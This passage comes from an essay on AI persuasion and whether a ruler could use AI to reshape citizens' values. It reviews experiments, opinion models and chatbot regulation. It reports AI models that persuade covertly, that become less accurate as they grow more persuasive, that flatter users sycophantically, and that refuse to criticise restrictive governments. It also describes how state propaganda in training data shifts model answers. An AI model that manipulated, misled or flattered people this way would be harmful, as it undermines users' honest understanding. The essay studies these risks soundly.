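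Most of this evidence comes from Germany and China, which economists chose because accidents of history made good comparisons possible there. Anja Neundorf and colleagues have asked experts to rate how heavily governments politicised schools and media in 160 countries since 1945. Researchers could use these ratings to test whether the same conditions mattered elsewhere, but they would also need data on what pupils came to believe, because the ratings only describe what governments did.

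## How persuasive AI is, in experiments and outside them

State indoctrination needed a large staff to teach classes, lead study groups and question prisoners, and some of those people were unconvincing or disloyal. The third premise of the reply to the plasticity argument is that AI makes deliberate value change cheaper or more effective, so that whoever controls the AI could use it to persuade each citizen individually.

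Researchers have tested AI's persuasiveness almost entirely on political opinions. In the most recent experiments, AI is more persuasive than even champion debaters. But researchers pay participants for their attention, and AI seems far less persuasive with people who use it for other purposes.

### Nine minutes with a chatbot

For *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, researchers from the UK AI Security Institute (a government body that tests AI systems) and several universities recruited 76,977 British adults for experiments covering 707 political issues. Participants rated a political statement from 0 to 100 before and after talking to one of 19 AI models that argued for a set position. A comparison group had no persuasive conversation. Participants could leave after two exchanges and still be paid, but on average they stayed for seven exchanges and nine minutes.

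The conversations moved opinions by 9.4 points on average, and by 15.2 points among people who initially disagreed. GPT-4o was 41% more persuasive in conversation than in a 200-word message it had written, although smaller studies by other researchers had found no such advantage. A month later, 36% to 42% of GPT-4o's effect remained, or roughly four points.

National elections are a harder test of persuasion because voters have often made up their minds. In *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues*, Lin, Czarnek and colleagues (2025) had chatbots argue for one of the two leading candidates before elections in the United States, Canada and Poland. In the American experiment, 2,306 people each talked with a chatbot for about six minutes. According to CBS News' *Campaign texts, now powered by AI*, chatbots that discussed policy moved Trump supporters nearly 4 points towards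 Kamala Harris on a 100-point scale, and Harris supporters 2.3 points towards Donald Trump.

Opposition supporters in Canada and Poland moved by up to 10 points. David Rand, a senior author of the research, said in Vanguard's *AI chatbots can influence voters* (2025) that about 1 in 10 participants in Canada and Poland changed which candidate they intended to vote for, compared with 1 in 25 in the United States. He cautioned that voting intentions are not the same as votes. About a third of the effect in the United States remained after a month.

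These effects are larger than those of typical video advertisements. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (2026), which tested seven models on 19,145 people, also found that chatbots were more persuasive than standard campaign advertisements. But an advertisement lasts only about half a minute, so part of the chatbots' advantage may come from holding people's attention for longer.

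### Many claims, delivered quickly

The British experiments also tested why the conversations work by giving the models different instructions. A model told to provide facts and evidence moved opinions by 10.6 points, while one told only to be as persuasive as possible moved them by 8.3. Moral reframing and deep canvassing, two techniques that campaigners admire, did worse than the simple instruction to persuade. Moral reframing presents a policy in terms of values the listener already holds. In deep canvassing, the persuader listens patiently and trades personal experiences.

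Across the eight strategies, each additional checkable claim was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion. The number of claims explained 44% of the variation in persuasiveness across all experimental conditions. Lin and colleagues' chatbots also became far less persuasive when they were instructed not to use facts.

Tailoring arguments to each person, which many people fear AI will do, added little. The researchers gave some models the participant's initial rating and written reasons for it, and trained others on details such as age and political party. Personalisation added 0.43 points on average, and no method added more than one point. A controller could therefore persuade strangers almost as well without keeping files on them. But the models had far less information about each participant than an assistant that has read a person's messages for years, and nobody has measured how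 much that information would add.

Larger models were somewhat more persuasive, gaining about 1.6 points with each tenfold increase in the computing power used for training. Later adjustments to a model's behaviour could matter more. Two versions of GPT-4o, released in August 2024 and March 2025, differed by 3.5 points although they were thought to be the same size.

The researchers also trained a second model to predict how much each possible reply would change a listener's mind, and had the chatbot send the highest-scoring one. This raised the persuasive effect of a small, freely available model from about 6 points to about 9, about the same as the older GPT-4o. Models of that size can often run on a laptop. A government would therefore find it hard to keep persuasive AI to itself, though it could still stop its critics from reaching an audience.

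Accuracy tended to fall as persuasiveness rose. Overall, 81% of the models' claims passed an automated fact-check. The newer GPT-4o was more persuasive when told to use plenty of information, but only 62% of its claims were then accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions. The researchers estimated that the most persuasive combination of model, training and instructions would move opinions by 15.9 points, and by 26.5 points among people who disagreed. Conversations using that combination contained about 22 claims each, and 30% of the claims were inaccurate.

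Inaccuracy did not itself make the models more persuasive, so the false claims may be a side effect. A model that has to produce many claims quickly may run out of true ones. A controller who wanted to stay accurate might lose little persuasiveness by checking the claims first.

### Debaters and canvassers

Older research found AI and humans about equally persuasive on average, according to a 2025 review of seven studies. The results varied widely with the model, the topic, and whether the AI held a conversation or wrote a single message. Karthik Tadepalli describes the review in a post discussed below.

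*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* compared newer models with much stronger human persuaders between October 2025 and May 2026. Listeners typed messages to a partner for about 14 minutes without being told whether it was a person or an AI. The best performers among the random online workers received £10, while the other human persuaders competed for prizes of up to £1,000. The debaters had all reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, and four were world champions. They chose the ten policy positions that all the persuaders argued for.

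| Persuader | Preparation | Average shift in opinion, in points |
|---|---|---|
| Random online workers | None | 4.7 |
| Professional canvassers | A week's notice of the issues | 6.9 |
| Best performers in a persuasion tournament | About 13 practice conversations | 7.2 |
| Elite debaters | About 8 hours of paid research | 8.3 |
| The same debaters after coaching | About 8 further hours with a coaching tool | 9.7 |
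| AI | Instructions to provide information | 13 to 14 |

The coaching tool let debaters talk to the AI that had beaten them, see how far each of their conversations had moved the listener, and read what the AI would have written at any point. After using it, they made 54% more checkable claims per conversation. Their persuasiveness rose by only about one point, which could be due to chance.

Slowing the AI down and shortening its messages made more difference. A debater typically took about 95 seconds to write 54 words, while the AI produced 294 words in under a second. When the researchers held the AI to roughly the debaters' speed and length, the number of checkable claims it made fell from about 37 per conversation to 12, and it did no better than the coached debaters. The AI's advantage therefore seems to come from how much it can say, and there is little sign that it argues better in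 the same number of words.

This advantage may not carry over to speech, because people cannot listen to 294 words a second. A person in the room may also earn trust in ways that a stranger typing online cannot. The experiment did not test speech or in-person conversation. Participants' sense that a partner had lied was almost unrelated to how many false claims the partner had made, so it gave them little protection from bad information.

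The researchers then tested whether AI could persuade people to donate money. Participants received a £1 bonus and could give any of it to Save the Children. Canvassers from a firm that had raised £824,297 for the charity increased the average donation by about 7p, while the AI increased it by 21p. But changing people's opinions does not guarantee that their behaviour will change. The researchers cite earlier experiments in which AI's effects on attitudes and on actions were unrelated, and in which providing more information had a smaller effect on political action than on opinions.

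In September 2026 the researchers contacted all the participants again. Among the 2,782 people who rated their political opinions again, 5 to 10 months after the conversation, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. The human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, which was indistinguishable from zero. When people received a new bonus a few months after the donation experiment, those who had talked to the AI or a canvasser gave no more than others.

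An effect of 1.9 points many months after one short conversation is still surprising, and makes it unlikely that participants had merely told the researchers what they wanted to hear. But the remaining effect is small and concerns opinion on only one policy. A controller who needed lasting change would have to repeat the conversation.

### Eight weeks of covert argument

In all these experiments, participants agreed to a conversation that somebody else had chosen. Jungherr and Rauchfleisch (2026), in *The Hidden Costs of AI-Mediated Political Outreach*, call this enforced exposure and say that most research on AI persuasion relies on it. Nature Asia (2025) noted that participants in the election experiments knew the AI would try to persuade them, so the results might not hold in real politics.

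Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested persuasion in conditions closer to ordinary use. He randomly assigned 3,160 participants to three groups for eight weeks. Some used a chatbot that secretly argued against their view of an economic policy whenever the topic came up naturally. Others used an unmodified chatbot. The rest used an unmodified chatbot and then had one conversation in which an AI openly tried to persuade them.

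The eight weeks of covert persuasion shifted attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations, and the single open conversation shifted them by 0.36, about ten times as much. On a yes-or-no question about the policy, these effects amount to 1 and 21 percentage points.

The open conversation worked about as well as those in the survey experiments. If opinions on a 100-point scale have a standard deviation of 28 points, for example, 0.36 standard deviations is 10 points. Kalla's participants were therefore not unusually hard to persuade, and the weak covert result needs another explanation. The policy may rarely have come up, since someone who used the chatbot for recipes and spreadsheets might never have seen the argument. Or a few remarks in answers about something else may persuade less than a sustained case. The difference matters to a controller, who could have the chatbot raise the topic more often,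 but weak remarks might remain weak however often it repeats them.

The small average is also somewhat uncertain. If the three groups were equal in size and people's before and after answers correlated at 0.75, the margin of error would be about 0.06 standard deviations. The covert arguments could then have had no effect, or up to a quarter of the effect of one open conversation. Even the higher figure would be modest for eight weeks of effort.

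Kalla concludes that survey experiments probably overstate the danger to democracies, because a chatbot cannot force users into an openly persuasive conversation. His result also counts against the common fear that hidden influence is stronger because nobody resists it. Costello and colleagues detected no loss of persuasiveness when they announced the AI's purpose in advance. Secrecy may still help a persuader whose audience would leave if it knew the persuader's purpose, but it meant that Kalla's covert chatbot had to wait for an opening in the conversation.

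However, the experiment lasted eight weeks, covered one policy and took place in a society where participants could hear other views. It did not test open persuasion by a state that can make people sit through it.

### Getting people to listen

Felix Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don’t panic, yet*, argues that being persuasive is easier than getting someone's attention, and that changing a view the person already holds is harder still. Simon, an Oxford researcher who studies AI's effects on society, expects these obstacles to limit both good and bad uses of AI persuasion for the foreseeable future.

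The cost of persuading a voter supports his view. An AI can hold a conversation for very little money, but a campaign must also pay to reach people. Simon reports that Zhongren Chen and colleagues, in *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (2025), estimated the full cost at $48 to $75 per persuaded voter, against $100 for traditional campaigning. A campaign with a million dollars could thus persuade 13,000 to 21,000 people instead of 10,000. That could decide a close election, but it falls far short of control over public opinion.

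Campaigns in the 2026 American midterm elections have run into the same obstacle. CBS News followed Ace Parsi, a Democratic candidate for Congress in West Virginia, whose campaign used AI to text voters. Its 23,000 messages led to about 400 conversations, or 1.7%. The consulting firm Vector Political had sent more than 3 million messages and started about 35,000 conversations, or 1.2%. If Parsi's conversations worked as well as those in the American election experiment, where one person in 25 changed their intended vote, 23,000 texts would have won him about 16 voters.

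Marty Santalucia, a partner at Vector, says that 10% to 20% of the people who reply continue for at least an hour. One woman told the chatbot about coming to terms with her parents' racism and said she had never shared the story with anyone. Santalucia was describing his own product, and one voter's story does not show that she changed her mind. Vector trains its chatbots in deep canvassing, which in the British experiments did worse than a plain instruction to persuade. But those conversations lasted only about nine minutes, and a technique that depends on trust may need longer.

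Parsi's campaign received a transcript of every conversation and a score for how strongly each voter supported him. He used the scores to find and call people who disagreed with him. A less tolerant politician could use the same records to identify his opponents, even if the chatbot persuaded no one.

Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, argues that every campaign and intelligence agency can now get AI that is more persuasive than human experts in tests, so its effects should be visible in the world. He finds no evidence of such effects and concludes that success in experiments has not led to success outside them.

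He is right that the burden of proof has shifted to anyone who predicts large effects. But small or moderate effects would be hard to detect. Polls often have a margin of error of about three points, so they would miss an AI that moved one voter in 200. Rival campaigns that use the same tools may also cancel out each other's effects. And campaigns have only begun to use AI. Katie Harbath, a consultant who used to work in Republican politics, told CBS News that they were "still very much in the experimental stage".

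Most important here is that competing persuaders may cancel each other out. Tadepalli's evidence is good news for open societies, where parties compete for the same voters, but it shows little about a country where one persuader has silenced the others.

Simon's attention bottleneck may also constrain the companies that run chatbots less than it constrains anyone who has to send unwanted texts. Hundreds of millions of people already talk to chatbots every week, sometimes about politics but mostly about other things. Kalla's experiment tested something close to this situation, and the chatbot had little influence on people's politics even though it had their attention in general.

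### Influence that nobody asked for

A chatbot can change people's opinions without being instructed to persuade. In *The AI's Poker Face* (2026), people talked aloud with an AI about a contested question, such as whether feminism had gone too far or not far enough. Their opinions shifted even when the AI had not been told to take a side. Users' value priorities also shifted without such an instruction in Rahman and colleagues' experiment.

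Shu, Karell and colleagues reported in *PNAS Nexus* in 2026 that AI-written summaries of historical events could also influence readers' opinions by how they presented the events. In a 2023 experiment by Maurice Jakesch and colleagues, people wrote a short text on whether social media is good for society, using an AI writing assistant whose suggestions favoured one answer. Both their texts and their responses to a later survey shifted towards that answer.

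The effects of many small slants may not add up to a large one over months, since Kalla's chatbot argued deliberately for eight weeks and hardly persuaded anyone. In the experiments with summaries and writing tasks, people saw the slanted material directly and gave their opinions soon afterwards. In ordinary use, people see it irregularly, forget much of it and hear other things in between.

A model's slant affects who holds the power to persuade. *AI out-persuades expert humans* points out that AI could strengthen whoever can afford the best systems, such as governments and large companies. Even if everyone had equal access, the companies that build the systems would gain influence, because they could decide which positions their models argue for. A ruler who used another organisation's model to persuade his citizens would therefore share control with its makers, whether or not he knew it.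 AI could also help small charities and activists compete with richer opponents, as the paper notes, but that depends on the activists being free to use it.

### Opinions, values and years of exposure

Nearly all of this evidence is about opinions on single policies or candidates. A person whose support for a tax shifts by 10 points may have learned something about the tax without changing her values. Even the donation experiment may not have changed participants' values. Most of them probably cared about children already, and the AI gave them a reason to act on that concern by presenting concrete facts about what a donation would achieve.

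The main mechanism may also work less well on values, which facts alone cannot settle. When the British researchers had models appeal to moral values or listen to people's experiences, the models became less persuasive. This could mean that values are hard to change, or that those appeals were a poor way to change opinions about policy. Only experiments that measure values directly could show which is true.

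The other gap in the evidence is the effect of repeated conversations. Suppose an AI conversation moves an opinion by 10 points and 40% of the effect is left after a month. If the effects of monthly conversations added up, the total would settle at about 17 points just after each conversation and 7 points just before the next. A controller could then keep opinions well away from where they started without ever making a permanent change. But later conversations might have less effect if people get bored, or more if they build on earlier ones. The paper on the debater experiment lists this as an open question.

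No experiment covers years of exposure. The follow-up of up to ten months measured the remaining effect of one or a few conversations, and Kalla's participants used their chatbot for eight weeks. The persuaders were also strangers to the participants, whereas an AI companion that someone has confided in since childhood would be more like the friends and partners whose influence Barnes stressed. The strong results from short conversations and the weak result from covert ones provide little evidence of how such a companion would affect a person's values.

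## Whether a ruler with AI could reshape a population's values

Participants in the persuasion experiments could end the conversation and hear other opinions the same day. A ruler who controlled a country's chatbots, schools and news could take much of that freedom away. To then reshape what people value, he would need control of the persuasive systems and a reason to use them, and the changes would have to last. These conditions are the last two premises of the reply to the plasticity argument.

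### How openness and control interact

A deliberately simple model, invented here for illustration, separates the effect of people's openness from the effect of control. Let *x* be a population's average values on a scale from 0 (what the controller wants) to 1 (what people would reach through moral correction). The controller has a share *s* of all the influence on people, and his critics have the rest. The truth advantage *a* is how many times more persuasive the critics are for the same share of influence, and *k* is people's openness. Each year, *x* changes by

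*k*[*a*(1 − *s*)(1 − *x*) − *sx*].

The critics' pull, *ka*(1 − *s*)(1 − *x*), weakens as *x* approaches 1, because less remains to correct. The controller's pull, *ksx*, weakens as *x* approaches 0. Values settle where the two pulls are equal, at

*x* = *a*(1 − *s*) / [*a*(1 − *s*) + *s*].

The result does not depend on openness. If the critics are three times as persuasive as the controller (*a* = 3) and each side has half of the influence, values settle at 0.75. If the controller has 90% of the influence, they settle at 0.25. At 100%, they settle at 0, however large the truth advantage is.

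A population's openness, *k*, determines how fast its values change. Suppose values, *x*, stand at 0.75 when a ruler raises his share from half to 90%. If *k* is 0.05, *x* falls to 0.5, halfway to its new resting place, in about 11 years. If *k* is 0.01, that takes about 57 years. In this model, the shift reverses if the ruler loses power. Once his share returns to half, the more open population recovers half of the lost ground in about seven years.

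Published models of opinion have a similar structure. In the Friedkin-Johnsen model, which *Intransigence or compromise* (2026) uses, each person repeatedly averages the opinions of the people she listens to with her own starting opinion, which is weighted by her stubbornness, a number from 0 to 1. The illustrative model is the special case in which everyone listens to two fixed sources, one at 0 and one at 1, and has a stubbornness of 0.

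Adding attachment changes the result. Suppose that after each year's influence, people move 5% of the way back towards their starting value of 0.75. With the controller at 90%, they settle at about 0.48 if *k* is 0.05 and about 0.66 if *k* is 0.01. So openness affects where people end up as well as how fast they get there, and the less open population keeps more of its old values. This version fits the panel studies better, since most adults in them drifted back towards a settled position, but children have no old values to drift back to. Attachment would also keep people closer to bad starting values when the critics had most of the influence.

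A controller doesn't have to reach everyone directly. *Opinion Dynamics* (2025), an overview of models of how opinions spread, treats stubborn people as influencing anyone connected to them by a chain of acquaintances. In these models, if the only stubborn person in a connected population is a broadcaster who never changes his mind, everyone eventually adopts his view, even those who hear it only from friends. A few equally stubborn dissenters are enough to prevent this.

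The illustrative model leaves out a great deal. It reduces values to one number and assumes that somebody knows which end of the scale is good. It holds the truth advantage constant, although a controller could choose claims that are hard to check. People in the model never lose trust in a source from hearing it too often, never profess something out of fear, and listen to every view. *A Tutorial on Modeling and Analysis of Dynamic Social Networks. Part II* (2018) covers models in which people ignore views too far from their own. In those models, the number of camps that form depends on the number of stubborn people in counter-intuitive ways, so a ruler who hired more people to repeat his views might not get the result he expected.

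### Why a ruler might prefer a divided public

In the illustrative model, the controller wants to move everyone to one end of the scale, but a ruler might have other aims. *Polarization by Design* (Kunievsky, 2025) models an elite that can enact a policy only if at least half of the public supports it. In each period, the elite learns which of two policies it now wants and can pay to shift public support. Each further shift costs more than the one before.

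The last period is the easiest to work out, because the elite has no future to plan for. If the public already supports its policy, it spends nothing. Otherwise it spends just enough to raise support to half, provided this costs less than the policy is worth. Suppose the policy is worth 1 and shifting a share *d* of the public costs 25*d*². If 40% of the public supports the policy, the elite has to shift a tenth of the public, which costs 0.25, so it does. If only 20% supports it, the cost is 2.25 and the elite gives up. The elite will shift at most a fifth of the public, so it can get whichever policy it wants as long as support for each is between 30% and 70%.

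Suppose better AI reduces the cost to 4*d*². The limit becomes a shift of 0.5, and the range widens to 0% to 100%. The elite could overturn even unanimous opposition, though it would only break even by doing so.

An elite that expects to stay in power has to consider that it may want the opposite policy later. Suppose 90% of the public supports today's policy, one more period remains, and the elite cares equally about both periods and is equally likely to want either policy in the next one. At the lower cost of persuasion, the elite does best to reduce support for its own policy to about 77%, because that makes a later reversal cheaper. At the higher cost, it does best to leave public opinion unchanged. Kunievsky proves that over an endless series of periods, a lone elite never moves opinion away from an even split, and that opinion reaches an even split faster when persuasion is cheaper.

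If two elites with opposite aims take turns in power, an evenly divided public is easy for the next one to win over, so the elite in power may try to push opinion just beyond its rival's reach. That point is 30% or 70% support if persuasion costs 25*d*², and unanimity if it costs 4*d*². In Kunievsky's simulations of a long contest, opinion can become entrenched on one side when persuasion is expensive. When persuasion is cheap, neither elite can put opinion out of the other's reach, and both keep the public near an even split.

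A ruler whose aims change might therefore want citizens whose values he can easily shift in either direction, rather than committed believers. This would not be capture as defined earlier, because the values he instilled would not be lasting. It would hardly help moral correction either, since he could shift the public back whenever it turned against him.

Kunievsky's model concerns support for one of two policies, which is much shallower than a value. Opinion in the model also stays where the elite leaves it, but in the experiments most of a conversation's effect faded within months, so a ruler would have to keep persuading real people. The model gives true claims no advantage and leaves out the harm that division causes, such as political violence, as Kunievsky acknowledges. A ruler who depended on soldiers would want far more than half of them on his side, and one devoted to a fixed doctrine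 would not need to insure against changing his mind.

### Who steers chatbots now

China has the most explicit rules. Its *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023) require companies that offer chatbots to the public to uphold "Core Socialist Values". Services that could shape public opinion must undergo a security assessment and file their algorithms with the authorities. By November 2025, 611 AI services and 306 apps had registered, according to CEIAS, a Central European research institute that studies Asia.

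A national standard that took effect that month, the State Administration for Market Regulation and Standardization Administration of China's *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025), requires developers to check a sample of a website or other source before collecting training data from it. They may not use the source if more than 5% of the content is "illegal and unhealthy". At least 90% of a model's sampled answers must be free of 31 listed risks, which include inciting subversion and harming the national image. Many of the other risks, such as discrimination and breaches of privacy, would worry regulators anywhere.

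Developers cannot comply just by making a chatbot avoid politics, because the standard's suggested tests include at least 500 questions that a model should not refuse, on subjects such as China's political system, its history and its heroic martyrs. The standard also covers models that run on a user's own device, which must receive updated lists of forbidden keywords whenever the device goes online. Georgetown University's CSET, which published the English translation, cautions that the stricter requirements may be hard to enforce because Chinese AI companies compete fiercely.

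*Political Censorship in Large Language Models Originating from China*, published in *PNAS Nexus* in 2026, compared Chinese and foreign models on 145 political questions. The Chinese models refused more often, gave shorter answers and made more errors. The gap narrowed on less sensitive questions, as expected if censorship were the cause, but the comparison cannot prove that Chinese regulations produced it. The study also did not test whether reading the answers changes citizens' values.

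Companies can steer chatbots too. In May 2025, Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, began bringing up claims of a "white genocide" in South Africa when users asked about other things. xAI acknowledged that a change to Grok's response software had steered it towards a political topic (Waight, Yang and colleagues, 2026, *State media control influences large language models*). Whoever edits a chatbot's instructions reaches all its users at once. Users noticed the change to Grok quickly because it was clumsy, but a slightly more favourable description of one political party would have been much harder to spot.

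In December 2025, xAI and the government of El Salvador announced a plan to bring Grok to more than 5,000 public schools and over a million pupils within two years. The plan would give a single system regular access to a large share of the country's children. Anyone able to change the system's instructions could change how it answers pupils' questions about history or the president. Grok could tutor pupils without teaching politics, and the plan is not evidence that anyone intends otherwise.

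Governments also influence chatbots they do not control, because developers train models on text from the web. Waight and colleagues searched the Chinese part of CulturaX, an open collection of training text, for documents that closely matched articles the Chinese state had scripted or selected. They found 3.1 million, which is 1.64% of the total and about 41 times the number of documents from Chinese Wikipedia. Among documents that mentioned particular political leaders or institutions, the share ranged from 3% to 24%. Only 12% of the matching documents came from known government or news sites, so a developer who blocked those sites would miss most of the material.

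To test whether such text matters, Waight and colleagues further trained Llama 2, a freely available model, on state-scripted articles. After 6,400 articles, its answers to Chinese-language questions about China were more favourable to the government than the original model's almost 80% of the time. The original model's answer to whether China is an autocracy was yes, but after training on 64,000 scripted articles, the answer was that China is a democratic country. Further training on other Chinese text also made answers more favourable, but by less.

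Commercial models show a similar pattern. When the researchers asked GPT-3.5 the same questions about China in Chinese and in English, human raters judged the Chinese answer more favourable to the government in 75% of pairs. For questions not about China, the figure was about 50%. The researchers also compared 37 countries that are each home to most speakers of their main language. Where the press was less free, models tended to answer more favourably in that language than in English. Waight and colleagues report that the main results held for newer models.

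Other differences between languages could explain part of this, and nobody outside the companies knows exactly what the commercial models were trained on. The comparisons also record only which answer was more favourable, not by how much. Waight and colleagues think the influence has so far been indirect and probably unintended, but worry that governments will now pursue it deliberately.

A ruler's critics can lose influence over AI training data by withdrawing their own pages from it. Li, Haider and colleagues (2026), in *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries*, count both independent public broadcasters, such as the BBC, and government-controlled outlets as state media. Among the state media pages in English web collections used for training, the share from controlled outlets rose from 39% in 2013 to 93% in 2025. The rise from about 60% to 93% came mainly from independent publishers blocking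 the programs that collect web pages. State media of both kinds made up only 0.19% of all English pages in 2025, but between 5% and 18% of pages in several languages with little text online.

Developers can reduce a government's influence on a model by filtering its training data. *TildeOpen LLM* (2026) describes a model whose makers filtered out Russian state propaganda. They argued that on some subjects Russian-language pages mostly reflect one official view, because the law suppresses the alternatives. But such filtering also gives the developer more say over which views a model learns.

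American companies may also accommodate foreign governments without being ordered to. Meta's Oversight Board, an independent body that reviews the company's content decisions, tested models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta. According to Fortune (2026), the models were more than twice as likely to refuse to criticise a government if its country restricts political speech.

### Making people listen

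Kalla's covert chatbot could address its subject only when it came up, but a ruler could make a conversation with the official assistant part of every school day, or a condition of promotion, a driving licence or a pension. China's Xuexi Qiangguo app already teaches its users the political thought of President Xi Jinping. Unlike a radio broadcast, a conversational version could question each user, answer objections and repeat whatever the user had not absorbed.

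No one knows whether people would find a compulsory conversation persuasive. Participants in the experiments had agreed to take part and had little reason to fear whoever ran the AI. The Beijing students kept reading foreign news after the payments stopped, which suggests that an incentive can start a lasting habit, but they had discovered something they valued. People might not find anything new to value in official doctrine they have heard since childhood. The AI in the experiments also persuaded mainly by supplying new information, and a ruler's AI might have little of that left by the fiftieth compulsory session.

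Fear would also make it harder to find out which methods of persuasion work. An AI system can learn to persuade if it gets accurate feedback on whether people changed their minds. But someone who could lose her job for giving the wrong answer will give the approved one after the first session, whatever she thinks. Every method would then appear to work equally well in the system's records. The ruler could learn more from anonymous surveys, if people still believed they were anonymous, or by having AI systems read private messages and track what people buy, watch and avoid.

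Changing values through schools is easier because children already have to attend and have few settled values. Suppose adulthood lasts fifty years, adults never change their values, and everyone who leaves school holds the ruler's preferred values. After 25 years, half of all adults would hold them. Even Nazi schools, however, came nowhere near instilling the regime's values in every student.

AI could remove some of the reasons why schools fall short of reshaping a population's values. A teacher who disliked the syllabus could skip a chapter or let her class see her dislike, whereas an AI tutor would teach it as written to every child. Parents would still have influence, as the lasting differences between East and West German families suggest. But parents who already hide their doubts from their children would have even more reason to do so if the children used the tutor on a tablet at home.

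### If the ruler no longer needs consent

A ruler who controls enough AI systems might not care what people think. David Duvenaud, a computer scientist at the University of Toronto, argued in a 2025 interview with Rob Wiblin that Western governments have treated their citizens well for two or three centuries because they needed them. Countries that educated people and gave them political power, he said, built stronger armies and more productive economies. By this argument, once AI can do the work and the fighting, governments will lose their reason to look after people and also their reason to win them over.

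In Kunievsky's model, the elite pays for persuasion only because it needs half of the public on its side. Without that requirement, it would spend nothing on persuasion. A real ruler who didn't need public support might still pay for it, depending on what the alternatives cost. Suppose that one citizen in fifty is a dissenter and that watching and containing each dissenter costs 100 a year, or 2 per citizen. A persuasion campaign that halved the number of dissenters would save 1 per citizen a year, so it would be worthwhile only if it cost less than that. AI would probably make both persuasion and policing cheaper, but nobody knows which cost would fall faster.

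Duvenaud thinks that people without jobs would have more time to protest and AI systems to help them organise, and that governments would respond by restricting freedoms. Such a government might find persuasion useful, at least until its controls were complete. He also doubts that this would need a tyrant, because competition between states would push any party in power in the same direction.

Some rulers would want to persuade people even if it brought them no practical benefit. A religious ruler may believe that his subjects' souls depend on their faith, and a vain one may want people to love him sincerely. Governments that depend less on their citizens' work still seem interested in messaging. Qatar and the United Arab Emirates, which have drawn much of their wealth from oil and gas, are among the sixteen countries with the most pages in Li and colleagues' collection, both in English and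 in other languages. This is weak evidence, since much of that material addresses foreigners and both governments still need officials and soldiers.

The objection therefore makes mass manipulation less certain, but it gives little support to the plasticity argument. Abolitionists could end slavery by changing their neighbours' minds because the neighbours voted, served on juries and sat in legislatures. If a ruler can ignore what people want, he can still ignore them after their values have improved. The population might then keep its ability to correct its values but be unable to act on them, and only a change in the ruler's own values would change how he ruled.

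### Whether rival systems could compete

A ruler's share of influence would be smaller if people could turn to other AI systems. In the illustrative model with a truth advantage of 3, reducing the ruler's share from 90% to 70% raises the resting place from 0.25 to 0.56. Moderate competition could therefore matter a great deal, and a ruler would have good reason to prevent it.

Chinese rules already let the internet regulator have other agencies take technical measures against foreign AI services that do not meet the requirements. Duvenaud expects governments in general to keep the most capable systems for themselves and to deny citizens any AI strong enough to organise an effective protest. They may fail, since small persuasive models are easy to copy and hide. But citizens might show as little interest in a smuggled chatbot as the Beijing students did in free access to foreign news.

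Rival AI systems may also have rival controllers. Li and colleagues had models answer questions about territorial disputes after retrieving articles from one country's state media, and the answers shifted towards that country's claims. The shift was largest with English-language outlets aimed at foreign readers. A citizen who avoided her own government's assistant might therefore end up using one that promoted another government's views. Competition between the two might weaken her ruler's influence on her opinions, but the truth advantage would help her only if someone was arguing for the truth.

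Even a rival source can repeat the ruler's message. If a citizen of a country without a free press gets past the block on an American chatbot and asks it about her government, she will probably ask in her own language. The government or its newspapers may have written much of what the model learned about politics in that language. Judging by Waight and colleagues' results, she would tend to get a more favourable answer than someone who asked in English, and she could not tell from the answer where it came from.

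## Whether rulers themselves could be captured

If a ruler can ignore what his people want, the plasticity argument depends on him and his successors changing their own minds for good reasons. A ruler who silences critics and picks advisers for their loyalty will seldom hear such reasons, which may make him hard to correct. He still relies on those advisers to tell him what is happening, so he may also be easy to steer.

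### Why rulers hear so little

The more people fear a ruler, the less he can learn from their praise. The economist Ronald Wintrobe called this the dictator's dilemma. A dictator can make everyone applaud, but then he cannot tell his supporters from people waiting for a rival, so he never knows how safe he is.

Capable ministers could tell a ruler more, but they are also more dangerous. *Dictators and their Viziers* (Egorov and Sonin, 2011) models a ruler whose ministers can betray him to plotters. Suppose that one plotter in five would succeed, and that a minister gains 10 by joining a successful plot and loses 5 by joining a failed one. A minister who cannot tell the plotters apart would lose 2 on average by joining, so he stays loyal. A shrewder minister can tell which plotter will succeed, and waits to join that one. Threats won't stop him, because a ruler who has been overthrown can't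 punish traitors. Weak rulers therefore tend to hire mediocre but loyal people.

In *Why Yes Men Are So Incompetent* (The Moscow Times, 2013), one of the two economists called this a toy model that gives a rough idea of how things work but not precise forecasts. The model covers only skill at judging plotters, and a minister who lacks that skill could still be good at moral argument. But a ruler who promotes people for loyalty will probably also pass over those who tell him he is wrong.

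AI-enabled power could ease the problem. A ruler with an army of obedient AI systems has less to fear from a clever minister, so he is freer to hire one. An AI adviser might seem even better, since it could be as capable as the best minister without the minister's ambition for the throne or fear of prison, but it is less clear whether it would contradict the ruler.

### Advisers that agree too much

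Chatbots tend to be sycophantic, flattering users and agreeing with them too readily. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee et al., 2026) compared 11 AI models with people who had answered similar requests for advice. The models endorsed what users had done or planned to do 49% more often than the people did. On Reddit posts where forum members had judged the poster to be in the wrong, the models sided with the poster 51% of the time.

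Cheng and colleagues then asked 800 Americans to discuss a real conflict from their own lives with either a flattering AI or a more critical one. Afterwards, those who had talked to the flattering AI rated themselves about 25% more in the right and were about 10% less willing to apologise or make amends. The differences were larger in two experiments where participants imagined a conflict and read a single reply. It made no detectable difference whether participants thought a person or an AI had written the reply, but those who considered the adviser objective were influenced more. In an earlier version of the paper, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) also found that the flattering AI was less likely to mention the other person's point of view. For a ruler, the other side may be a persecuted minority whose views he already seldom hears.

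These experiments compared flattering AI with critical AI, so they cannot show whether a ruler would be better off with no AI. Conlon and Schwardmann (2026), in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, compared decisions made with and without AI. About 1,500 US adults each faced ten decisions, such as how much money to share with a stranger or how to invest. They said which way they were leaning, then decided either alone or after talking to a chatbot for about three minutes.

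The ordinary chatbot raised 63% more arguments for the user's leaning than against it, but it still brought the choices of people who leaned in opposite directions closer together, by 0.22 standard deviations. Of 249 researchers whom Conlon and Schwardmann asked for predictions, 82% had expected it to push those choices further apart. When the chatbot had instructions to be more flattering, people's choices were about as far apart as without any chatbot.

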